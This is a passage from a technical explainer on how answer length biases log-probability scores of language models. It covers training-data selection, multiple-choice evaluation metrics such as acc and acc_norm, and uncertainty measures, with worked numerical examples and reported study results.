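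Shi and colleagues correct for both trends by subtracting from each token's log-probability an amount that grows with the token's position in the answer and in the sentence. They also cap very high scores. In a test with ten answers per question, these changes raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 67.85% to 68.76%. A full correction might raise it further, because under the default settings the subtracted amount grows by only 0.01 per 10 tokens of the answer and 0.025 per 5 tokens of the sentence, which leaves most of both trends in place.

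### Long steps in reasoning data

The rise within sentences can bias the choice of training data. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions written by larger ones. Some choose the solutions to which the small model gives the highest average log-probability, on the theory that it learns best from text that suits it. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested what this method selects in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. They had four large models each write five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems. They scored all 16,000 solutions with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept the five highest-scoring of the 20 for each problem.

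The solutions they kept had longer reasoning steps, where a step is roughly a sentence. Steps in the rejected solutions averaged about 30 tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point. If f is the share of tokens that begin a step, the average for the whole solution is

f × (average of the first tokens) + (1 − f) × (average of the other tokens)

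If the first token of each step has an average log-probability of −6 nats and the other tokens average −0.4, a solution with 10-token steps averages −0.96 nats per token and one with 50-token steps averages −0.51. The solution with longer steps scores better even though neither its first tokens nor its later tokens are more predictable.

The first token doesn't seem to be the whole cause. In one of the paper's examples, an 8-token step that begins "But again" averages −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening averages −0.41. Without the first token, the averages are −1.51 and −0.33, so about two-thirds of the gap remains. The second token is also improbable in both steps, which fits the gradual rise in token probability that Shi and colleagues found within sentences.

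Within each large model's output, longer solutions tended to have higher averages. Yet the selected solutions were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens against 15,400 for the rest. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote longer steps, and its solutions had higher averages than the other models' at every length, so the selection drew too heavily on it. Someone who looked only at the total length of the selected solutions would have concluded that the average favours short text.

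Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses linear regression to estimate how the share of first tokens affects the average, and subtracts that effect. They then trained four small models on the selected solutions. Averaged over the models and two sets of problems, dropping the first tokens improved accuracy by 6.28 percentage points and the regression by 9.08, compared with an existing method that averages each step separately.

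Their other comparisons, with simpler ways of choosing the training solutions, show how badly the plain average did. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems:

| Solutions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest plain average | 59.4% |
| Shortest | 71.2% |
| Random choice | 73.2% |
| Lowest score after the regression correction | 77.4% |
| Longest | 77.8% |
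| Highest score after the regression correction | 80.0% |

Selecting solutions by the plain average was much worse than choosing at random. Even the solutions with the lowest corrected scores did 18 points better than those with the highest plain averages, so most of the gain came from removing the bias. The corrected score seems to contain some useful information, because the highest scores beat the lowest in all 16 combinations of model and test.

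### Forced tokens in a fixed catalogue

The effect of near-certain tokens is especially clear in the recommendation systems that Li and colleagues studied. These systems store their catalogue of titles as a prefix tree, which lists at each step the tokens that continue at least one title. Once the tokens so far match only one title, that title determines the remaining tokens.

Suppose title A has three tokens with log-probabilities of −2 nats each, and title B has three tokens at −2.2 nats each followed by five forced tokens at zero. A is more probable, because its log-probabilities sum to −6 and B's sum to −6.6. But the per-token average ranks B first, at −0.83 against −2 for A. Li and colleagues' weighted average gives the forced tokens no weight. If all the other positions have the same number of options, A scores −2 and B scores −2.2, so A ranks first.

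Li and colleagues varied the strength of the ordinary length correction on two datasets. Recommendations got worse as the correction got stronger, and almost no correction worked best. Their weighted average helped on all three datasets. It raised ranking accuracy from 0.0124 to 0.0224 on office products and from 0.0073 to 0.0098 on books. The paper's main result, a 16.82% improvement over the best competing methods, also includes a separate change to how much attention the model gives to long titles in its input. That change contributed little; without it, the score on toys fell only from 0.0195 to 0.0192.

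### Testing a score for leftover bias

The simplest check is to plot the score against length. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) does this for a model that scores proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The summed log-probability fell by about 1.96 per amino acid, and length explained about 75% of the variance. Adding 1.96 back per amino acid improved the model's scores for proteins with insertions and deletions. Plotting the corrected scores against length shows whether any slope remains.

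A slope is only a correlation, and it can mislead when the plot mixes prompts or sources. In Wang and colleagues' data, pooling the four large models hid the trend within each one. It is better to plot candidates for the same prompt and separate them by source. Even when the line is flat, short texts can still supply most of the winners because their averages vary more.

For this reason, the lengths of the winning texts also need checking. Li and colleagues divided titles into five groups by length, each accounting for a fifth of users' actual choices in the test data. A system without length bias should therefore recommend titles from each group about 20% of the time. They found that the plain sum and the ordinary length correction were biased in opposite directions.

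Appending neutral filler gives more direct evidence of cause. A tester adds a sentence with no useful content to one candidate, scores it again and records whether it now beats its rivals. The answer is no better than before, so a higher score is a bias. The tester should try several kinds of filler, because an abrupt sentence may be improbable and lower the average, while a repeat of the last sentence may raise it. A higher score shows that padding can raise the average, but not that real candidates contain padding. If the score doesn't rise, it may still favour long steps or words split into several tokens.

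The sum, the average, the power correction and the length bonus all rank candidates the same way if they have the same number of tokens, so comparing such candidates shows how well log-probability tracks quality without any effect of length. If the higher-scoring candidate is the better one much less often when lengths differ, the correction may be at fault. But pairs of different lengths may also be harder to judge, so it helps to try several corrections on the same pairs.

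Candidates with the same number of tokens can still differ in format or in the length of their steps. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which studies how models that read images revise their answers, compares two option letters or two written-out answers, never one of each. This removes a large difference in form before any averaging.

Finally, a slope in the score against length is a bias only if quality doesn't have the same slope. To find out, someone has to grade a sample of candidates without using log-probabilities, for example by checking their final answers, and plot the grades against length. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the longest solutions were better training data than the shortest, so a score with no slope would have missed a real advantage. Other explanations also need ruling out, as when Li and colleagues checked that short titles were not simply more popular in the training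 data.

A regression of the score on both length and grade estimates how much the score varies with length among candidates of equal quality. But if the grader gives long answers higher grades than they deserve, the score's bias towards long text will look like a difference in quality.

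## Scoring the options of a multiple-choice question

Researchers often test a language model with multiple-choice questions and count the option with the highest log-probability as its answer. This avoids grading free text and also works on base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The options usually differ in length, so the choice of length correction can determine which one counts as the answer.

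### Two accuracies from the same scores

The tester puts the question in the prompt, adds one option after it, and uses forced scoring to sum the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, leaving out the question's. After doing this for every option, the tester picks the option with the highest sum, with or without a correction for length. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the pick is right.

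EleutherAI's evaluation software reports two accuracies for every multiple-choice task. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* defines them, acc uses the plain sum and acc_norm divides the sum by the option's length in bytes. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb to make sugar, and a model gives these scores:

| Option | Bytes | Sum | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 6 | −3.0 | −0.50 |
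| nitrogen | 8 | −5.0 | −0.63 |
| water vapour | 12 | −4.8 | −0.40 |
| carbon dioxide | 14 | −3.5 | −0.25 |

Oxygen has the higher total log-probability, so the model gets the question wrong under acc, but carbon dioxide has the higher log-probability per byte, so the model gets it right under acc_norm. The correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the next question asks which gas animals need to breathe, and oxygen scores −2.0 and carbon dioxide −4.0, the model gives the right answer more than seven times the probability of the wrong one. But per byte, oxygen scores −0.33 and carbon dioxide −0.29, so the model gets the question wrong under acc_norm.

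Both accuracies come from the same run of the model, so reporting both requires no extra run. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used the per-token average on most tasks, according to EleutherAI. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, it instead took the option's log-probability given the question and subtracted its log-probability without the question. The only reason it gave was that this improved performance.

### How the bias depends on the lengths of the options

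Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, analysed when each kind of accuracy is appropriate and how its bias depends on the distribution of option lengths. On real benchmarks, dividing log-probabilities by length often over-corrected, replacing a bias towards short answers with one towards long answers.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for equally good options, each token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 nats on average, and starting the answer lowers it by another 4 nats because an answer could begin in many ways. The expected total log-probability of an n-token option is then −4 − 0.5n.

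| Tokens | Sum | Average | Sum + 0.5 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −2.50 | −4 |
| 10 | −9 | −0.90 | −4 |
| 20 | −14 | −0.70 | −4 |
| 28 | −18 | −0.64 | −4 |

The sum puts the longer option 4 nats behind in both the 2-versus-10-token and the 20-versus-28-token comparison, because its bias depends only on the difference in length. The average instead favours the longer option. A 2-token option needs a sum 3.2 nats better than expected to tie with a 10-token one, while a 20-token option needs a sum only 1.1 nats better than expected to tie with a 28-token one. Averaging therefore over-corrects most when some options are only a word or two long.

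In this model, the plain sum and the average are both fair if all the options have the same length. If the lengths differ, the sum is still fair if extra tokens don't lower the log-probability, and the average is still fair if starting an answer doesn't lower it by an extra amount. Dividing by bytes has the same problem as averaging, because it also spreads the penalty for starting an answer over the length of the option.

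Results from *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, fit this account. For prompts whose options had similar lengths, acc and acc_norm did not differ significantly. When the lengths varied slightly, most models scored lower on acc_norm than on acc, which the researchers had not expected.

A higher acc_norm doesn't prove that the correction removed a bias. Correct options are often longer than wrong ones, so a score that over-corrects for length can gain accuracy by favouring long options. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) describes a geology test in which the correct option was at first the single longest in over 55% of questions, against the 25% expected by chance. Correct options averaged 86.6 characters and wrong ones 69.8. After the developers lengthened 136 wrong options, the correct option was the longest in 43.2% of questions.

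### An explicit prior on answer length

Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. This removes any linear effect of length and needs no extra runs of the model.

The simplest weighting that removes a linear effect is exponential. If c is the typical loss per token, multiplying each option's probability by e^(cn) and dividing by the total over the listed options gives

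posterior of option i = exp(Sᵢ + c·nᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + c·nⱼ)

where S is an option's summed log-probability and n its number of tokens. The exponent is the sum plus a per-token bonus, as in machine translation. With only a few listed options, the total is always finite, so the result is a proper probability for each option.

The 2-token and 10-token options in the table are equally good by construction. Converting their plain log-probability sums into probabilities gives the 2-token option 98%, while converting their per-token averages gives it 17%. With c = 0.5, each option gets 50%.

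The result depends on c, which a tester can estimate by fitting a line to the sums. If the correct options tend to be the longest, their higher scores flatten the line and make the estimate too low. Fitting the line only to the wrong options would avoid this.

Oostermeijer found that Bayesian accuracy consistently had less length bias than standard or length-normalised accuracy, across benchmarks and with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. However, on a test where the correct option is usually the longest, removing the bias towards long options can lower accuracy while making it a better measure of the model's knowledge.

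### Dividing by a content-free baseline

A prior on length treats all options of the same length alike, but some phrases are predictable whatever the question. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this in text classification, where the options are category names. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic, scoring labels by the plain sum of log-probabilities led it to choose short ones such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Scoring by the per-token average spread the choices more evenly over lengths, but the model then chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

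The paper's remedy, normalised contextual calibration, has two steps. It takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, and then divides it by the same quantity for an input with no content. The researchers averaged this baseline over five inputs: an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask placeholder and "Lorem ipsum". With a single baseline input, the logarithm of the result is

(S − S₀) / n

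where S₀ is the label's summed log-probability after the empty input. This is PMI divided by the number of tokens.

Suppose "Sports" is one token and has a log-probability of −2.0 with the real input and −3.0 with an empty one. "Business & Finance" averages −1.2 per token with the real input and −1.3 with the empty one. Ranking by average log-probability puts "Business & Finance" first, although the input barely changed its score. Calibration subtracts the empty-input score, which gives "Sports" 1.0 and "Business & Finance" 0.1, so "Sports" ranks first.

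The researchers tested the method on eight classification datasets and three multiple-choice tests, with five solved examples in each prompt. They measured macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. This score balances missed cases against false alarms in each category, then averages across the categories.

| Model | Classification: sum | Average | Calibrated | Multiple choice: sum | Average | Calibrated |
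|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 38.7 | 39.6 | 49.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 58.8 |

Averaging alone made little difference to classification and added 2 to 3 points in multiple choice. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 10 points over earlier methods. In the classification results above, the calibrated score beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points, though that method is not always shown here. Gains on individual datasets were sometimes much larger. For example, calibration raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.3 to 67.7 on sorting newsgroup posts by topic.

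The correction also lowered some scores. On a news dataset with four labels, the same model scored 83.8 with the plain sum and 78.0 with the correction. The five solved examples already covered all four labels, so the model had little bias left to correct.

Dividing by the baseline without first taking the geometric mean is essentially the ordinary PMI correction, and it performed badly. With it, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 15.4 on classification. On the multiple-choice tests, it raised the OpenBookQA score from 24.8 to 33.2 but cut the score on another science test, QASC, from 51.3 to 22.8. The researchers explain that it favours long labels by penalising short ones too heavily. Errors in the baseline could also contribute, since they can add up over the tokens of a long label and this method doesn't shrink them by dividing by n.

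### How far the question moves an option

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, also compare an option's score with and without the question, but divide the change by the score without it. If S is the option's summed log-probability with the question and S₀ the sum without it, their score is

(S − S₀) / (−S₀) = 1 − S / S₀

The normalised probability shift by the question (NPSQ) is 0 for an option that the question doesn't affect and 1 for an option that the question makes certain. PMI's highest possible value is −S₀, which varies between options, so a long or unusual option has more room to gain. If the question raises one option's log-probability from −20 to −10 and another's from −40 to −26, the second has the higher PMI (14 against 10), but the first has the higher NPSQ (0.50 against 0.35).

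To find out how much the wording of the options matters, the researchers took the two highest-scoring options for each question and split the gap between them into a part that remained when they removed the question and a part that the question added. If the first part was larger, they counted the decision as driven by the options. This was true of about 50 to 60% of decisions when the prompt did not list the options and the model scored their full text. When the prompt listed the options, the figure was 20 to 40%. Dividing by length did not reduce these shares, and sometimes raised them. (Cho and colleagues describe acc_norm as a per-token score, although the EleutherAI software they used divides by bytes.)

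On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the options drove 52% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions under the plain sum when the prompt did not list the options. About a third of these decisions were correct, compared with 59% of those driven by the question.

The researchers then replaced one wrong option in each question with irrelevant text. When that text was "Hello, everyone." on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, the plain sum picked the greeting 93% of the time and accuracy fell by 54 points. A longer greeting, which thanked the audience and promised to explain the project's next steps, hurt the length-normalised score more. On a set of school science questions, that score picked the long greeting 41% of the time and accuracy fell by 18 points. NPSQ picked either greeting less than 0.2% of the time.

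This clearly shows that both accuracies can reward irrelevant text, but it is an easy test for NPSQ. A greeting is about as likely without the question as with it, so its NPSQ score is close to zero by design. Wrong options in real tests are usually on topic, so the question raises their probability too. The accuracy results on the original questions are therefore better evidence of how well NPSQ works. NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the usual scores when the prompt did not list the options, and slightly lower accuracy when it did. It also changed the ranking of some models.

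### When longer options win by letter

A model can also answer with a letter. The prompt then lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters. Each letter is normally a single token, so the length of the options doesn't enter into the calculation of the scores, though it can still affect which letter the model chooses.

In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models that read both images and text which of four descriptions fitted a picture of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish. They had GPT-4o rewrite the options so that all four were long, all four were short, only the correct one was short, or only the correct one was long. On bird pictures, with species names left out of the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 64.9% of the time when all the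 options were long. Its accuracy fell to 26.6% when only the correct option was short and rose to 93.4% when only the correct option was long.

This bias can reverse the ranking of two models. On the same bird questions, GPT-4o beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 92.8% to 80.0% when the correct option was long, but lost by 45.2% to 54.5% when it was short. These results suggest that length imbalance can affect models unequally, whereas the geology test's developers argued that their remaining imbalance would affect all models equally and so leave comparisons valid.

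The researchers tried two familiar corrections on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the results for birds without species names:

| Score | Correct option short | Correct option long |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| Length normalisation, mild (α = 0.1) | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Length normalisation, full (α = 1) | 41.9% | 85.8% |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% |

Each correction helped when the correct option was short and hurt when it was long. Averaged over the two conditions, full normalisation gained 0.8 to 4.7 points across four sets of questions, while the effect of PMI ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.5.

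The direction of the normalisation result is puzzling. The paper's formula divides an option's log-probability by a power of its length. Log-probabilities are negative, so a long option that beats a short one before the division will still beat it afterwards. Increasing α should therefore never help a short correct option against three longer ones, yet accuracy rose from 30.5% to 41.9%. Dividing a positive quantity, such as a probability, would produce the reported pattern. The table is good evidence that a fixed correction improves accuracy on one group of questions at the expense of the other, but it doesn't show how acc_norm would behave.

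In another experiment, the researchers asked the model about each option separately and chose the one with the highest probability of "Yes". This reversed the bias on the same bird questions. Accuracy was 62.8% when the correct option was short and 45.7% when it was long. With four long options, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 58.4%, perhaps because the model could no longer compare them.

### Letters, full answers and the ranking of models

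Answering by letter also requires the model to connect each option to its label. Some models that can rank the full answers score close to chance when they have to choose a letter. Biderman and colleagues compared the two formats on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. They tested older open models and reported plain accuracy, without solved examples in the prompt.

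| Model | Full answers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The order of the models barely changes. Only the two weakest swap places, and both score near 25% with letters. The gaps between models change a great deal, with Mistral-7B leading Llama-2-7B by under 7 points with full answers and by almost 30 with letters. Comparing a letter score from one company's report with a full-answer score from another's could easily give the wrong order.

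For small models early in training, the scoring method can change the order in which models rank. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared two evaluations of six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different collection of text. Developers use small models like these to decide which collection to train a large model on. One evaluation scored full answers by plain accuracy without a length correction. The other used letters, divided scores by the number of characters and measured the probability of the correct answer. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With six models and no ties, the rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs, and the collection that ranked first under one evaluation ranked last under the other.

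The switch to letters is a more likely cause of this reversal than the length correction, because models this small have generally not learned to answer with letters. The length correction probably had little to do with it, since dividing by characters makes no difference when every option is one letter. The evaluations also differed in how they combined the tasks and rescaled the scores.

Qian and colleagues also compared many evaluation methods on three criteria: whether scores rose steadily during training, clearly differed from chance, and ranked models consistently. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, scoring full answers won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and scoring answer letters won 20%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters was slightly better than the alternatives for the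 small models, winning 55% of its comparisons. These criteria favor stable scores, and a consistently biased score can also be stable.

A third format lists the options in the prompt but still scores their full text. The model can compare the options without using labels, but the scores again depend on length. Cho and colleagues found this format vulnerable too. When they replaced a wrong MMLU option with a sentence asserting that it was the best match for the question, 25% of answers changed under the plain sum and 39% under the length-normalised score.

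Even the scores of single-letter answers depend on tokenisation. Many prompts end with "Answer:", and the space before the letter can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed the models' ranking.

Testers who write their own options can avoid the length problem by giving every option the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at. It uses short answers with equal token counts, such as "16-bit", and compares the plain sums of their log-probabilities. This method is practical for short answers in a fixed format but much harder for full sentences. The tester also has to recheck the counts for each tokenizer.

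## Judging how far to trust an output and picking the best of several

A multiple-choice test supplies the candidate answers, but more often a model writes its own. An application can then use log-probability to flag low-scoring answers as likely to be wrong, or to keep the highest-scoring of many answers sampled for one question. Flagging compares answers to different questions, where a long answer may be a sign of a hard question. Length is a weaker sign of difficulty when choosing among samples, because they all answer the same question.

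### Where length enters each measure of uncertainty

Researchers usually reverse the scores, so that a higher number means less reason to trust the answer. In the table, S is an answer's summed log-probability and n is its number of tokens.

| Measure | Definition | Where length enters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | −S | Every token adds to it |
| Perplexity | exp(−S / n) | Divides by n |
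| Mean token entropy | Entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over positions | Divides by n |
| Sequence entropy | −S, averaged over sampled answers | Grows with the usual length of the answers |
| Normalised sequence entropy | −S / n, averaged over sampled answers | Divides each sample's sum by its own n |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of samples that share a meaning | Through the probability of each sample, with or without normalisation |
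| MARS | Negative weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities | Half of each token's weight is 1/(2n) |

The first measure is named for the assumption that the answer is the most probable output. In practice, the answer is usually the output of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step.

Malinin and Gales introduced the entropy of whole sequences as a measure of uncertainty for models that generate text one token at a time. Without normalisation, the average of −S over samples estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. A request for an essay therefore gets a far higher value than a request for a capital city, even if the model is certain of every fact in the essay. Malinin and Gales divided each sample's sum by the sample's length to make long and short answers comparable, and most later methods do the same.

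Semantic entropy handles competing wordings by sampling several answers, using a second model to group those that imply each other, and adding up the probabilities within each group. How length is treated can decide which group dominates. Suppose one sample is "Lyon", a single token with probability 0.05, and four others are differently worded seven-token sentences that name Paris, each with probability 0.001. With raw probabilities, the Paris group totals 0.004, or 7% of the combined probability. With the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each Paris sentence scores 0.37 and the group has 97% of the total. Counting samples gives the Paris group 80% and doesn't require log-probabilities.

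In the form that Bakman and colleagues give, the normalised version can also give a group a total above 1, which is impossible for a probability. It adds the geometric means within a group and takes the logarithm of the total. If "Paris" scores 0.6 and "It's Paris" scores 0.7, the total is 1.3, and the group's contribution to the entropy is negative. Rescaling the group totals to add up to 1 avoids this.

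MARS, Bakman and colleagues' own method, keeps the division by length but gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. The weight of a token is

w = 1/(2n) + u/2

where u is the token's importance and the importances add up to 1. To find u, they removed one phrase at a time from the answer and asked a small model trained to grade answers whether the shortened version still matched the original. They then trained a single model of 110 million parameters to estimate the phrases and their importance in one pass.

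Suppose the answer to a question about the Red Planet is "Mars is the Red Planet", with one token per word. "Mars" has a log-probability of −2 and the other tokens −0.1 each, so the plain average is −0.48. The weighted average spreads half of the weight evenly over the tokens and assigns the other half by importance. If "Mars" has all the importance, its weight is 0.6 and the weighted average is −1.24. Adding 15 more tokens at −0.1 raises the plain average to −0.20, but the weighted average only to −1.10. The weighted average still rises a little because the added tokens take some of the evenly spread weight away from "Mars".

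Practical advice on when to normalise is rough. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for tasks with short answers and length-normalised ones for tasks with long answers. This can work if a task's answers are all of similar length, but the choice matters least then.

### Subtracting the trend with length

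In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly these scores depend on length and then removed the dependence. They had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, solve grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and summarise news articles (XSum). For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length on 2,000 random examples. Lengths and scores were on scales from about 0 to 1, so a slope of 0.45 means uncertainty rises by 0.45 from the shortest outputs to the longest. Their "perplexity" is the negative average log-probability, without the exponential.

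| Task | Slope of −S | Slope of −S / n | Slope of mean token entropy | Slope of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Maths problems | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| News summaries | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |

Translation quality here is the score from COMET, a learned translation metric. Quality in maths is the share of correct answers, and summary quality is the score from AlignScore, a learned measure of factual consistency.

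For translation, uncertainty computed from the summed log-probability rises steeply with output length, although quality hardly changes. Uncertainty computed from the average falls, because later tokens are usually easier to predict. The other seven translation datasets showed the same pattern, with slopes of 0.33 to 0.52 for the sum and −0.01 to −0.09 for the average.

The evidence against the sum is stronger than the evidence against the average. Vashurin and colleagues say that most of the trends in translation quality were not statistically significant, but their full results for Llama show significant slopes in 16 of 24 combinations of dataset and quality metric. Nearly all are 0.1 or less in size, which is small compared with the slopes for the sum but not with those for the average. On the 2019 German–English set, COMET fell by 0.18 over the range of lengths, while the uncertainty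 computed from the average fell by 0.05.

The correction is ordinary linear regression. On a set of outputs that need no grading, fit

predicted uncertainty = α × length + β

and then use the residual, which is the actual uncertainty minus the predicted one, as the new score. Take the slope of 0.45 for German–English and suppose that β is 0.10. A short translation with a length of 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.25, and a long one with a length of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.40. The line predicts 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the short one and 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.46 for the long one. The residuals are 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06 and 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06. Before the correction the long translation looked less trustworthy, and after it the short one does.

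For the sum of log-probabilities, this amounts to the per-token bonus used in machine translation, with its size estimated from the data. The same procedure also works on scores already divided by length, where a bonus would normally make no sense.

For maths and summaries, where quality does depend on length, Vashurin and colleagues also fitted a second line, to quality against length, and subtracted its prediction as well:

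corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − predicted uncertainty − predicted quality

If quality falls with length, the last term raises the estimated uncertainty of long outputs again. This step needs graded examples, though 500 gave almost the same results as the full set.

The slopes for maths explain which scores the correction helps. Accuracy falls by 0.28 over the range of lengths, so a good uncertainty score should rise by roughly that much. The averaged score falls by 0.11 instead. For two solutions half the range apart, the correction adds 0.5 × (0.11 + 0.28), or about 0.19, to the averaged score of the longer one relative to the shorter. The summed score rises by 0.42, so its length bias was already in the right direction and only somewhat too strong.

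### How much the regression helps

Vashurin and colleagues judged the scores by the prediction-rejection ratio. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as a user throws away the most uncertain ones. Rejecting at random gives 0, and rejecting in exact order of quality gives 1. These are the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the correction, with translations graded by COMET:

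| Measure | German–English | Finnish–English | Maths | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −S | 0.39 → 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| −S / n | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

Averaged over models and translation datasets, the correction raised the sum's ratio by 0.09 under COMET and 0.18 under another metric, MetricX. It raised the average's ratio by 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. On maths, it raised the average's ratio by 0.09 and left the sum's unchanged, as expected from the slopes. It barely changed a measure based on how much sampled answers overlap in wording, which had only a weak trend with length in translation. Quadratic and cubic curves were not consistently better than a straight line.

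The gain is smaller than these averages for the sum suggest if one can choose the best measure for each task. For Llama, the best ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on Czech–English translation, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 on maths. On summaries, removing the trend left the best ratio at 0.37, even though the average had its steepest trend there. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that other sources of uncertainty may dominate in such cases.

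Assuming that quality doesn't depend on length made the results slightly worse for Finnish–English. With XComet, another learned metric, as the measure of quality, the best ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.49 for Llama, from 0.42 to 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.45 to 0.42 for EuroLLM 9B. XComet's scores rose with length for all three models, by between 0.07 and 0.17. Mean token entropy, the best measure before the correction, fell with length, which matched the rise in quality, but the correction removed this trend. The second regression would probably have helped here, but Vashurin and colleagues used it only for maths and summaries.

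### When the measure of correctness is also biased

All of these comparisons depend on grades, which can have a length bias of their own. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that a biased score can then look good for the wrong reason. They consider AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

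Random grading errors do limited harm. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, Santilli and colleagues' formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With A = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the measured value is 0.71. Every score's margin above chance shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the scores stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1.

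If the errors do depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, the ranking can change. ROUGE-L, a common way to grade short answers, counts the words that an answer shares in order with a reference answer. Its usual form is an F1 score, which combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. Its summed log-probability is also lower than that of the single word, so the sum gets credit for detecting an error that didn't happen.

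Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of grading answers, on four question-answering datasets and four models. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, a format in which this kind of grading error is likely. The ranking of the measures changed with the grading method. The researchers had four people grade each of 450 answers. On the answers where all the graders agreed, ROUGE-L's F1 score clearly favoured short answers, whereas AlignScore separated right from wrong at every length. AlignScore and a large language model used as a judge agreed best with the human graders.

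One of their checks, easy enough to add to any evaluation, is to use the answer's length as if it were an uncertainty score. Length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty measures when answers were graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last under the two model-based graders. If length does well under one grading method and badly under another, that is a strong sign that the first method is biased.

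If a length score does well under every method, long answers may really be wrong more often. To settle this, a tester can take answers that people agree are right and check whether the automatic grader marks the long ones wrong more often. The equal-length comparison described earlier also works here, since a score that relies only on length will drop towards an AUROC of 0.5.

Length probably does carry real information in the systems studied in *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), where several copies of a model discuss a question before answering. Over 20 combinations of model, system and test, the summed log-probability had an average AUROC of 62.1% and perplexity only 56.0%. Word-overlap grading can't explain this gap, because *UMAS* checked the answers against a key or by running the code. Harder questions may lead to longer discussions and more errors, as on the maths problems above.

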